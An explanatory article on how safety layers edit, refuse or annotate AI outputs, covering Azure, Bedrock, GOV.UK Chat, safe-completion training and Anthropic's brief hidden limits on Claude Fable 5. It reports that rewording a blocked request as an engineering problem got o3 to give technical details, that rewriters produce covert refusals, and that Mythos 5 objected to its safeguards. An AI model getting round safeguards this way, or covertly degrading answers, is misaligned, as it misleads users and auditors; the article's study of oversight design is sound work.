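# Should safety layers edit, refuse, or annotate an AI system's outputs?

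## What can a safety layer do to an AI system's output?

A safety layer is software that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI model and can intervene before anyone receives it. Companies add these layers to language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because training alone does not reliably stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon or giving the wrong dose of a medicine. When the layer finds a problem, it can edit the answer, refuse to deliver it, or annotate it by attaching a warning to the unchanged text. The operator also decides who is told about the intervention.

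These decisions affect more than the person who asked the question. Other programs act on AI answers, auditors read them months later, and developers sometimes train new models on them. If a layer changes an answer without marking the change, all of them receive the altered text as though the model had written it.

### From request to stored answer

A user, or a program working for one, sends a request. An input check may examine it before the model does any work. The model then generates an answer, the *raw output*. An output check examines that text, and the user or the next program receives the result, the *delivered output*. The operator then keeps the raw output, the delivered output, both or neither. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI systems in use, describes a safety layer as one that "blocks or modifies content that violates documented policy". The checks usually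 depend on a *classifier*, a model that scores text for a category of risk and triggers an intervention when the score passes a threshold.

A safety layer's options depend on where it runs. Before the model answers, there is nothing to rewrite or label, but the layer can refuse the request or use a *fallback*, passing it to a less capable model. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the same filter at different points in 1,250 test conversations, deliberately heavy with harmful requests. Blocking based on the response alone left 85.68% of conversations with a safe, relevant answer, compared with 47.84% when blocking based on the request alone. However, it also let harmful answers through in 2.40% of conversations, up from 1.28%. The researchers explain that the underlying model already handled many alarming requests safely, and filtering requests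 prevented it from giving those good answers.

Output checks also have drawbacks. The system must either hold the text back until the check finishes or retract words the user has already seen. If the model can run commands or send messages, a check on its final answer may come too late to prevent harm from those actions.

### What the model declines and what the layer withholds

A chatbot's "I can't help with that" can come from the model itself or from a safety layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" during development from external ones that monitor and control a system in use. When a model refuses because of its training, it writes the refusal itself, and the delivered output is identical to the raw output unless a safety layer changes it.

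Users cannot easily tell these cases apart, and researchers have to count them separately. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a small language model behind an external filter and sorted every request into one of four outcomes: answered, refused by the model, blocked at input, or blocked at output. Their test set included 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. With the filter on the input, 27 of those were counted as unanswered, 24 because of the filter and three because of the model. One of the three was actually a good answer that a keyword detector had mistaken for a refusal.

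In practice, the boundary between a safety layer and the model is less clear. Some layers use the same model to classify its own output, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes checks built at Anthropic that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. Both count as safety layers here because they are separate from the model's ordinary process of generating an answer and can override it.

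### Two separate choices

An *edit* is any change to the content of an answer, such as masking a phone number, deleting a sentence or rewriting a paragraph. Deliberately weakening an answer is also an edit. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic briefly did this for some requests to its Claude Fable 5 model without notifying users. A *refusal* withholds all or part of an answer and tells the recipient so. An *annotation* adds a warning, label or machine-readable flag to an otherwise unchanged answer.

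Deciding whom to tell about a change is separate from deciding what to change. A designer can inform nobody, the user, the program that called the model, an auditor, or some combination. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) mocked up three ways of removing doubtful claims from AI answers: deleting the words without a trace, replacing them with "[..]", or replacing them with "[text removed due to uncertainty]". All three remove the same words, but readers can see the removal only in the last two, and they learn the reason only in the third. Do and Geyer also tried vague rewording, so that a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move to another country in the 1950s. Readers can't tell from the reworded text that it was changed.

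| What happens to the content | Recipient gets no notice | Recipient gets notice |
|---|---|---|
| It changes | Silent edit | Disclosed edit |
| Some or all of it disappears | Silent edit, by deletion | Refusal, full or partial |
| It stays as the model wrote it | Flag sent only to an auditor | Visible annotation |

This table lists "edit" as a row and "silent" as a column. People arguing about safety layers often confuse the two, treating an objection to secrecy as an objection to changing text at all.

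A rewrite can also come close to a refusal. Hu and colleagues had a second model rewrite answers that their filter had caught, then used an AI judge to look for "covert refusals", rewrites that in effect declined the request. In their main public set-up, the judge found 31 in 146 rewrites. When they removed the option to refuse openly, it found 106 in 230. The exact shares are uncertain because they rest on one automatic judge's ratings, but forbidding refusals evidently does not eliminate them.

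A safety layer's notice to the user can be general or detailed. *Output guardrails* (2024) reports that the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, considered naming the rule an answer had broken, but for their pilot chose a general message that the answer had triggered a guardrail.

### One wrong dose, delivered five ways

Suppose an adult asks an assistant how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to take for a sore back. The raw output reads: "Take one or two 500mg tablets, leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than 12 tablets in 24 hours." According to *Paracetamol for adults*, a guide from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the dose and spacing are right, but the daily maximum is 8 tablets, and too much can damage the liver. The mistake is easy to make because two tablets every four hours adds up to 12 in a day.

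The output check catches the error. Suppose also that a reminder app made the request for the user and will set alarms based on the reply.

| Delivery | What arrives | What the user knows afterwards | What the app has to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | The answer, with 8 in place of 12 | The right limit, and nothing about the error | The number 8, with no flag |
| Disclosed edit | The same, marked "corrected by a safety check" | The right limit, and that the model gave a different one | The number 8, plus a flag if the operator supplies one |
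| Refusal | "A safety check withheld this answer. Ask a pharmacist." | That an answer existed, but no dose | An error code, or a sentence where it expected numbers |
| Partial answer | Dose and spacing, then "Daily limit withheld. See the packet." | Most of the advice, and which piece is missing | Two tablets, four hours, no maximum |
| Annotated original | The answer with 12, then "This limit may be too high. Check the packet." | The wrong limit, and a reason to doubt it | The number 12, plus a flag if the operator supplies one |

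The silent edit looks best for this user, who gets the right number without fuss. But it works only because the layer had the right number to insert. If the layer had simply deleted the clause about the daily maximum, the remaining advice would still permit twelve tablets a day, and the user would have no hint that a limit was missing. The partial answer contains exactly the same instructions as that shortened advice and differs only in including a notice. Rewriters in real use do lose important information. When Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewritten answers, they found that some on subjects close to self-harm had lost the crisis-line details in the original.

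The outcome is different for the app, because it extracts the number and discards the rest, including any warning written for people. The annotated original could therefore produce alarms for twelve tablets. The partial answer could too, if the app calculates what is missing.

An auditor who later reads only the delivered text can see the model's actual mistake only if the safety layer annotated the original output. A silent edit reveals nothing, a disclosed edit shows that a correction took place but not its size, and both kinds of refusal hide the error. To recover the mistake in these cases, the auditor needs an *intervention record*, which stores the raw output, the action, the reason, and the version of the rule or classifier that triggered it. The version matters because operators revise these systems after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies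 that serve their own models and seven that host models for others. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the system in use was the one its safety documents describe.

### Most interventions fall on harmless answers

Classifiers are often wrong. They can intervene on a harmless output, which is a *false positive*, or miss a harmful one. Lowering the score at which a filter intervenes usually reduces missed harms but increases false positives. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tests, the small model alone answered 73.2% of requests labelled harmful. A filter that blocked every request scoring 0.5 or more cut that to 2.4%, but raised the share of harmless questions left unanswered from 1.2% to 10.8%. A looser scheme blocked only requests scoring 0.9 or more and checked the answers to those with middling scores. It answered 5.6% of harmful requests and left 4.0% of harmless questions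 unanswered. For example, the strict filter blocked "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59, but the looser scheme allowed it because the model's answer scored only 0.03. A person who read the 13 responses blocked by the answer check found six of them harmless.

Those questions were chosen to be hard. Harm is rare in ordinary traffic, so most of the outputs a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful outputs and 999 harmless ones.

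| | Layer intervenes | Layer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful outputs | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless outputs | 999 | 98,901 |

This classifier is right about 99% of the time, and still only 90 of its 1,089 interventions, or 8.3%, land on a harmful answer. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through the same count for systems that interrupt suspected fraud calls. If *b* is the share of outputs that are harmful, *t* the share of those the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless outputs it flags, then the share of interventions that are correct is

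*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same classifier, the share of interventions that are correct rises to 47.6% if one in a hundred outputs is harmful and drops to 0.9% if one in ten thousand is. At the original base rate, correct interventions outnumber false ones only if the false-positive rate *f* is below about 0.09%.

The best deployed systems flag far less than 1% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05%, down from 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier version. But a low flag rate does not by itself show that most flags are correct, because their classifiers look for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which is presumably much rarer than one output in a thousand. Better evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who replayed two days of production traffic, 150,454 requests, through their filter. With the check on responses, it blocked 0.114% of turns, and about four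 in five of those blocked turns (0.093% of all turns) had a safe request. An automatic grader assigned the labels, because privacy rules barred people from reading the conversations, so some labels may be wrong. A safe request can also occasionally draw a harmful reply. Even with generous allowance for both, the typical person blocked by a safety layer has probably done nothing wrong.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the safety layer does. Suppose the model had written the correct limit of 8 tablets and the classifier had flagged it anyway. A refusal would deny the user a correct answer. A warning would cast doubt on a true number, but the user could check it against the packet. A silent edit might replace the number with something vaguer or false, and the people who could catch the mistake would not know to look for it.

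### Trust, reliance and five tests

Researchers who study these effects distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice and distinguishes three kinds of reliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means telling the two apart and acting accordingly. Trust and reliance can conflict. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered human teaching staff more credible than AI systems but turned to the AI anyway, partly because asking a person had social downsides.

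A user who follows the silently edited paracetamol answer acts on correct advice, but their trust in the model is based on a number the model did not produce. They may then place the same trust in another product that runs the model without that check.

Five tests apply to any choice between editing, refusing and annotating. The first, trust, is whether users' confidence in what they receive, and how they act on it, matches its quality. The second, auditability, is whether someone can later establish that the model wrote 12 and why the user saw 8. The third, agent behaviour, is how the choice affects *downstream agents*, the AI systems and programs, like the reminder app, that act on a delivered output, sometimes before any human reads it. The fourth is the effect on training data, since a stored conversation containing the 8 makes it look as if the model gave an answer it never gave, and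 a developer may train the next model on it. The fifth, oversight, is whether the people who decide where a model is fit for use can find its errors. If 100 answers in 100,000 contain a dangerous dose, the layer silently corrects 90 of them, and the operator keeps only the delivered text, those people will find at most ten.

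## How are outputs edited, refused and annotated in practice?

A company that rents an AI model through a cloud platform usually gets a safety layer with it. A developer chooses on a settings page what the layer does when it finds a problem, and the options vary by product. Some layers can mask a name but cannot correct a sentence, and some attach warnings that reach only the calling program.

### The settings on offer

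On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, classifiers grade each answer as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can choose between two actions. According to Microsoft's overview, "Annotate" returns the classifiers' findings with the unchanged text, while "Annotate and block" returns the findings but withholds the text. By default, according to *Configure content filters*, Azure blocks answers graded medium or high, so a slightly violent answer is returned in full with "low" in its metadata. Developers need Microsoft's approval to use annotations alone for these four categories, according to *Content filtering*. For AI agents, which use tools and take actions themselves, Azure does not offer annotation without blocking.

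Developers can easily set the severity threshold backwards. The "low" setting is the strictest because it flags everything of low severity and above, yet Microsoft labels it "Least restrictive" in the same overview. A developer who trusts the labels and picks "high" to be careful gets a filter that flags only the most severe content.

Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has three actions, which the developer can set separately for requests and answers. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, *block* replaces the content with a prepared message, *mask* replaces personal details with tags, and *detect* reports what the filter found without changing anything. Masking works only for sensitive information, so Bedrock cannot cut one dangerous step from an otherwise useful answer and has to block the whole answer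 or let it through.

AWS presents detect mode as a way to test a filter before switching it on. At the "high" filter strength, Bedrock blocks content even when its classifier has low confidence that the content is violent. In detect mode, a developer can see how often that would happen without blocking anyone. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at Uber, called shadow mode. Engineers ran their filter on live traffic without enforcing its decisions, then updated its rules to cover legitimate requests they had overlooked. On the engineers' own benchmark, the filter's false-approval rate was 4.7%, against 25.0% for a generic AI guardrail.

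Open-source toolkits leave more of the choice to the developer. In Guardrails AI, a library of checks for model outputs, each check has its own failure action, which can raise an error, ask the model to try again, apply an automatic fix, drop the part that failed, return nothing, or let the text through and log the failure. NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit, lets developers write checks that reject or alter an answer.

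| | Edit | Refuse | Annotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Reports whether it redacted personal data | Blocks above a chosen severity | Severity grades and detection flags |
| Bedrock | Masks personal data and custom patterns | Substitutes the developer's message | Detect mode, intended for testing |
| Guardrails AI | Fixes or drops the failing part, or asks the model again | Raises an error or returns nothing | Logs the failure and delivers the text |
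| NeMo Guardrails | Alters the text as the developer specifies | Rejects the answer | Can return a log of the checks that ran |

Some companies offer the same choices under other names. Databricks, a data platform, lists pass, sanitize and block as the possible results of a check. Slack tells customers that its workplace assistant "may modify or block requests and generated content", but users can't tell from this general notice which sentences were changed.

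Settings can also override one another. On Azure, an agent's guardrail completely replaces that of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence checks on the user's request and the final answer but none on tool calls, so nothing scans the instructions it sends to its tools, whatever the model's own settings. A developer can also name a different policy in the header of a single request. An intervention record that stored only the usual settings would be wrong for that request.

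### Masking leaves the original somewhere else

Masking is the most common edit in these products and the easiest to notice. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes replacing personally identifiable information (PII) with tags, so a name becomes {NAME} and an email address becomes {EMAIL}. Readers can see from the tag that something was removed and what kind of information it was, so masking discloses the edit even without an explanation.

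Masking can damage the text. AWS suggests masking for summaries of calls between customers and service staff. If a summary says that one named person promised another a refund, both names become {NAME}, and the reader can't tell who owes the money. In "I am 40 years old", AWS's detector treats "40 years" as the age, which would leave "I am {AGE} old". The detector also needs context to work well, because the same string of digits might be a user ID or an encryption key. AWS therefore advises developers not to send it single words or short phrases.

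Along with the masked answer, Bedrock can return a trace of what the filter did, and the trace's `match` field contains the original value. AWS designed it that way so that applications can use the detection in their own logic, but a developer who stores the full response also stores the phone number that the mask removed. Bedrock's invocation log, if enabled, also keeps the original request.

The monitoring company Datadog has a compliance rule, *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Sensitive Information filter enabled*, that requires blocking sensitive data rather than masking it, so that the data stays out of logs. According to AWS, however, the invocation log's input field holds the unmodified request whatever the guardrail does, so a phone number that a user typed would be logged even if the guardrail blocked the request. Keeping it out requires a separate log-protection setting.

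Bedrock's filter also skips what the model sends to its tools. When an agent saves a customer's contact details to a file, for instance, the email address is saved unmasked. The user might see {EMAIL} on screen while the file contains the real address.

Deleting or correcting a false claim is harder, because the layer has to identify which words are wrong. Azure's groundedness check compares an answer with the documents the model was supposed to use. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes an annotate mode, which returns the positions where unsupported text starts and ends (for example, characters 27 to 127), and a filter mode, which blocks the answer. An application's developer could use those positions to highlight the passage or cut it out, so the developer chooses between annotating and editing. In 2024 Microsoft also previewed a feature that rewrites unsupported sentences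 to agree with the source documents.

### Rewriting often makes text safe by changing the subject

Rewriting outputs with a second model is a recent technique. For *Aligner* (2024), Ji and colleagues trained a small model on questions, answers and corrected answers so that it could improve poor answers. Developers could attach it to a larger model without retraining that model. The researchers scored the corrected answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both matter because a rewriter can make any text harmless by removing its content. Hu and colleagues found a version of this problem when their rewriters refused covertly or dropped crisis-line details.

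A newer method is meant to change as few words as possible. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a classifier built from a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. To judge a text, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and compares how well it can restore them when the text is assumed to be safe and when it is assumed to be unsafe. To rewrite a text, it hides one word or word fragment at a time and measures how far the unsafe score falls. It then replaces the ones that contributed most to that score with others that suit a safe text. It repeats this until a different classifier, Qwen3Guard 8B, accepts the result or the limit on edits is reached.

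The researchers report that, with the largest budget tested, this method made 60.7% of unsafe texts acceptable to the judge, compared with 40.9% to 53.0% for thirteen other ways of choosing which words to replace. The results for each dataset are more informative than the overall figure. The method converted 99% of unsafe texts in XSTest (a set of short test questions), 55% in a second dataset, and 17% in OpenAI's moderation dataset. These results average 57.0%, which does not match the reported 60.7%.

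All of these texts were users' requests, so the experiment does not measure how well the method would repair a model's answers, which are often longer and contain facts that need to stay correct. It also does not measure how much of the original meaning survived. The researchers' example suggests that an edit can remove all of the original meaning along with whatever the judge would object to. The request "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe."

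The judging method may also inflate the results. Because rewriting stops as soon as Qwen3Guard accepts a text, any unsafe text that it wrongly accepts counts as a success. In the same paper, Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms, was about 69 out of 100 on two of the three datasets. Some of those errors would instead make the rewriter look worse. Lek and colleagues call the rewriting a proof of concept, and their results give little support for letting such a tool alter answers unsupervised.

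A safety layer can also edit the user's request before the model sees it. The user then gets the model's answer unaltered, but it may answer a question they did not ask. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, released in 2023, rewrote prompts partly for safety and partly to add detail. Its programming interface returned the new wording in a field called `revised_prompt`, so developers could compare it with the original and show users both. In the end-of-the-world example, such a field would at least show the user why the assistant had started talking about cosmology.

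### How a refusal reaches the application

Programs receive refusals in several forms. For streamed responses on Azure, a blocked request produces an error with HTTP status 400, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. A blocked answer returns status 200, the code for success, and only the field `finish_reason: "content_filter"` shows that the filter stopped it. Microsoft charges for the text generated up to that point. On Bedrock, a message set by the developer replaces the answer, and the `stopReason` field is set to "guardrail_intervened", according to Barking Iguana's blog post *Guardrails, Watermarks, and Refusals*.

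A program that checks only whether the call succeeded will miss some of these refusals. The reminder app from the paracetamol example might treat "Sorry, I can't answer that" as a valid response and search it for a number of tablets.

OpenAI's refusals can also affect later requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company considers capable enough at hacking to need extra safeguards. If a customer's traffic looks suspicious often enough, OpenAI temporarily withdraws access to those models, and further requests return the error code `cyber_policy`. The suspension can cover the customer's whole organisation unless the customer has given each end user a separate identifier. For customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI also checks individual requests, and the error may arrive partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI acknowledges that it will occasionally flag legitimate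 security work. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex sometimes use a fallback instead of refusing.

Operators also decide how much a refusal reveals. Kong makes gateway software that sits between applications and AI models. According to Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, the application by default gets a status 400 error with a message but not the name of the guardrail. In "stealth" mode, it gets a generic status 403 (forbidden) error, which may lead an honest developer to waste time checking passwords and permissions. But Lek and colleagues warn that detailed scores and highlighted words could help someone probe a filter and write around it. An operator can address both concerns by keeping the details in its own records and telling the user only that a safety check intervened.

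### Warnings for software and warnings for people

Azure returns its annotations as data fields, which users see only if the application displays them. Besides the severity grades, they show whether a check detected something, whether it filtered the text and, for personal data, whether it redacted anything. Microsoft urges developers to display one of these annotations, the one for code that a model reproduces from a public repository. It can include a link to an example of the source and the name of its licence, and the user may need both to use the code legally.

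GOV.UK Chat is a British public service that combines refusals with warnings. The Government Digital Service, which builds the government's shared online services, launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the version tested in late 2025. That version first searches each question for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise, the model writes an answer from government guidance, and a second call to a language model checks the answer before the user sees any of it.

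The second call returns a verdict and a list of rule numbers. In *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the example "True | "3, 4"" means the answer broke rules 3 and 4, and the software translates those numbers into names. So the operator can see which rules the answer broke even when the user gets a general message. The department says it keeps questions, answers and the details of individual model responses for 12 months, which should allow staff to work out why a user didn't receive an answer.

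When the developers planned the check in 2024, they considered a separate model call for each rule. *Output guardrails* records that they put all the rules into one call because it was faster and cheaper, though less transparent. They were also willing to let some bad answers through during a closed pilot, and paid particular attention to false positives, which would have made the service less useful.

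*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026) reports that people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate answer during two pilots with about 26,000 questions, and all of them failed. Ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem. GDS rates 90% of answers as accurate, and many of the rest answer only part of the question. For these errors, GOV.UK Chat relies on warnings and links to the original guidance. But when a warning appears on every answer, users can't use it to identify the one in ten they should doubt.

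GOV.UK Chat can give more specific notice when it lacks information. If the official guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) concludes that a partial answer that acknowledges its limits, or no answer at all, is better than a misleading one.

### Streaming forces a choice between delay and exposure

Users of GOV.UK Chat wait an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. Most chatbots avoid this wait by streaming, or showing the text as the model writes it. GDS found that users liked streaming, but adopting it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails, because a check that needs the whole answer cannot run until the model has finished writing.

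A middle way is for the layer to collect a chunk of text, check it and release it before moving on to the next. This is the default on both Azure and Bedrock. Alternatively, the layer can show text immediately and check it in the background, which both platforms call asynchronous filtering. On Azure, the warning may then come up to about 1,000 characters after the harmful text. The application has to remove what the user has already seen.

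| Delivery | Wait before the first words | Detected harmful text that may reach the user first |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then show it (GOV.UK Chat) | The full writing time, plus the check | None |
| Check each chunk, then show it (Azure and Bedrock by default) | One chunk, plus the check | Earlier chunks that looked harmless on their own |
| Show text at once and check behind it (asynchronous) | No added wait | On Azure, up to about 1,000 characters |

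The trade-off depends largely on chunk size. Suppose the model writes *v* characters a second, the layer collects *B* characters before each check, and a check takes *c* seconds. If the layer holds the text back until it is checked, the first words appear after *B*/*v* + *c* seconds. If it shows the text immediately, the user may see up to *B* + *vc* characters before the check finishes.

Microsoft estimates that each checking point adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. If a system generates 200 characters a second and checks them in chunks of 200, with each check taking 0.1 seconds, the user waits 1.1 seconds when the system holds each chunk until it has been checked. If the system instead shows text as it is generated, the user may see 220 unchecked characters. Halving the chunk size reduces these figures to 0.6 seconds and 120 characters.

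Smaller chunks require more calls to the filter, as Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* points out, and give the classifier less context. Umbraco, which makes website management software, warns that its streaming filter can leak part of a phrase that is longer than the window it scans. Its checks that use a language model run only after the whole answer has streamed, so they can mark the request as failed but cannot withdraw text that a user has already read or a program has already acted on.

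Asynchronous filtering also limits which edits are possible. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* states that Bedrock cannot mask personal data in this mode. The filter can stop the rest of the answer, but a phone number may already be on the screen by the time the filter recognises it. In one of Microsoft's sample exchanges, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words start to stream, and then a message with no answer text flags protected material somewhere in a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters and ends the stream.

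The wrong paracetamol answer is under 120 characters long. An asynchronous filter could therefore let all of it through before flagging it, and by then the reminder app could have set alarms for twelve tablets. Developers still have a strong incentive to use this mode. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for programmers, passes on users' advice to switch to it when text arrives slowly and in large pieces. When Microsoft introduced asynchronous filtering in 2023, it limited the mode to approved customers because harmful text might appear before the filter caught it. It now offers the mode to all customers.

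### Training the model to give the safe part of an answer

OpenAI has tried to reduce the need for outside edits by training models to write partial answers themselves. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model how to remotely ignite a material used in fireworks. It refused when asked bluntly but gave full technical details when the same request was worded like an engineering problem.

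Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance without operational details when a topic is restricted, and refuses with a reason and an alternative when it can't safely help even in part. In the second stage, the model produces answers to safety-related requests, and two automatic graders score each one from 0 to 1. One grades safety (*s*) and the other helpfulness (*h*), and the model's reward is

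*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer that breaks the rules badly has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low *h*. Suppose a full answer to a borderline request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer with a safe alternative scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the third. When asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to provide the numbers, pointed to professional safety standards and offered a circuit template with the values left blank.

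The researchers compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In a controlled test of two otherwise matched models, the safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe as the other model on the rest, but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones, but those models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

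GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. In a test of 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's rule-breaking answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

The controlled model's safe answers to malicious requests also became more helpful, gaining more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and so rewards any model that adds safety advice or an alternative. The human comparison is more convincing. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules compared how the controlled models answered a sample of requests on illicit topics. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained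 model's.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach than OpenAI, which replaced some refusals with partial answers. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

A safe completion can read exactly like an answer that a safety layer has edited. When a layer removes a dangerous step, the raw output still contains it. In a safe completion, the model leaves the step out itself, so the transcript accurately records what the model wrote and an auditor has no fuller answer to recover. The user may still not know that anything is missing. OpenAI's reward gives credit for clear, well-reasoned refusals but has no separate term for telling users that an answer is partial.

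An outside filter can also undo the effect of this training by reacting to the question rather than the answer. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe requests and then with unsafe ones, and asked classifiers to judge only the response. Qwen3Guard's flagging rate was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe requests, and LLaDA-Guard's was 6 points higher. The rates barely changed for two classifiers that use separate instructions for judging requests and responses. If a developer uses a classifier like Qwen3Guard to filter the outputs of a model trained on safe completions, the classifier may block many of the careful partial answers that the training was meant to produce.

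## What happens when a provider limits its model without telling users?

Safe-completion training changes a model for everyone before release. Anthropic's June 2026 policy for Claude Fable 5 was narrower. It weakened the model's answers to certain requests during use, without notifying the users who sent them. Anthropic reversed the policy within about 48 hours.

### Two days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company also offers the same model, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. In Fable, classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training another model on a stronger model's outputs. When a classifier triggered, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice.

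A further safeguard covered frontier language-model development, the engineering work behind the most capable models. Anthropic's examples included systems that spread training across many computers and the design of specialised chips. The company disclosed this safeguard in Fable's 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safety measures. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limits would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would give a worse answer instead of passing the request to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

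Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives the company's reasons for the limit. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict customers who ignored them.

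Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman reported that Anthropic had decided by 10 June to make the limits visible. Anthropic published a revised card on 11 June, then suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It has since restored access to Fable, but outsiders had almost no time to test the 0.03% estimate while the hidden limits were in place.

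Some press reports confuse the hidden safeguard with the one against distillation. WinBuzzer (2026), for example, reported that suspected distillation requests would "now fall back visibly" to Opus 4.8, but those fallbacks were already visible. The launch announcement, which Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, promised to tell users whenever a distillation request fell back. The mistake matters because the two safeguards affect different people. Distillation involves collecting a model's outputs to train on, while a programmer could trigger the hidden limit by asking for help with a training system.

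### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods in the card: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It did not describe its own versions of them in that passage, so the examples here are generic.

*Prompt modification* changes the text the model reads. Software might add an instruction to stick to textbook material, or remove a detail the model needs to give a specific answer. The user sees only their original request.

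*Steering vectors* act on the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a steering vector, researchers can run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as detailed and vague answers, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. If *h* stands for the activations at some layer and *v* for the steering vector, the operator replaces *h* with

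*h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. With the right *v*, the model writes vaguer answers. The operator can turn this on for one request and off for the next.

*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT) trains a small add-on without changing the model's original weights. An operator could train an add-on that makes the model worse at chip design, then apply it only to flagged requests. In a common version called low-rank adaptation, the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of a grid of weights *W*, where *B* and *A* are much thinner grids. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

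With all three methods, as with a safe completion, the model writes only the weakened answer, so there is no fuller answer to recover. An intervention record could store the original request, the classifier's score and the change to the prompt or model, but someone would have to run the request again without the limit to find out what the user lost.

### What the first version did to the model

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as expecting the hidden limits to have "minimal behavioral impact" beyond making Claude less effective at developing frontier models. But in section 7.6 of the card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures and "apparent distress" in running copies of Mythos 5. The company compares this to "answer thrashing", in which a model swings back and forth between answers.

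Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and internal activity, and found no more in the version it launched than in the model without these safeguards. It also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic believes it had resolved the main ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some objections.

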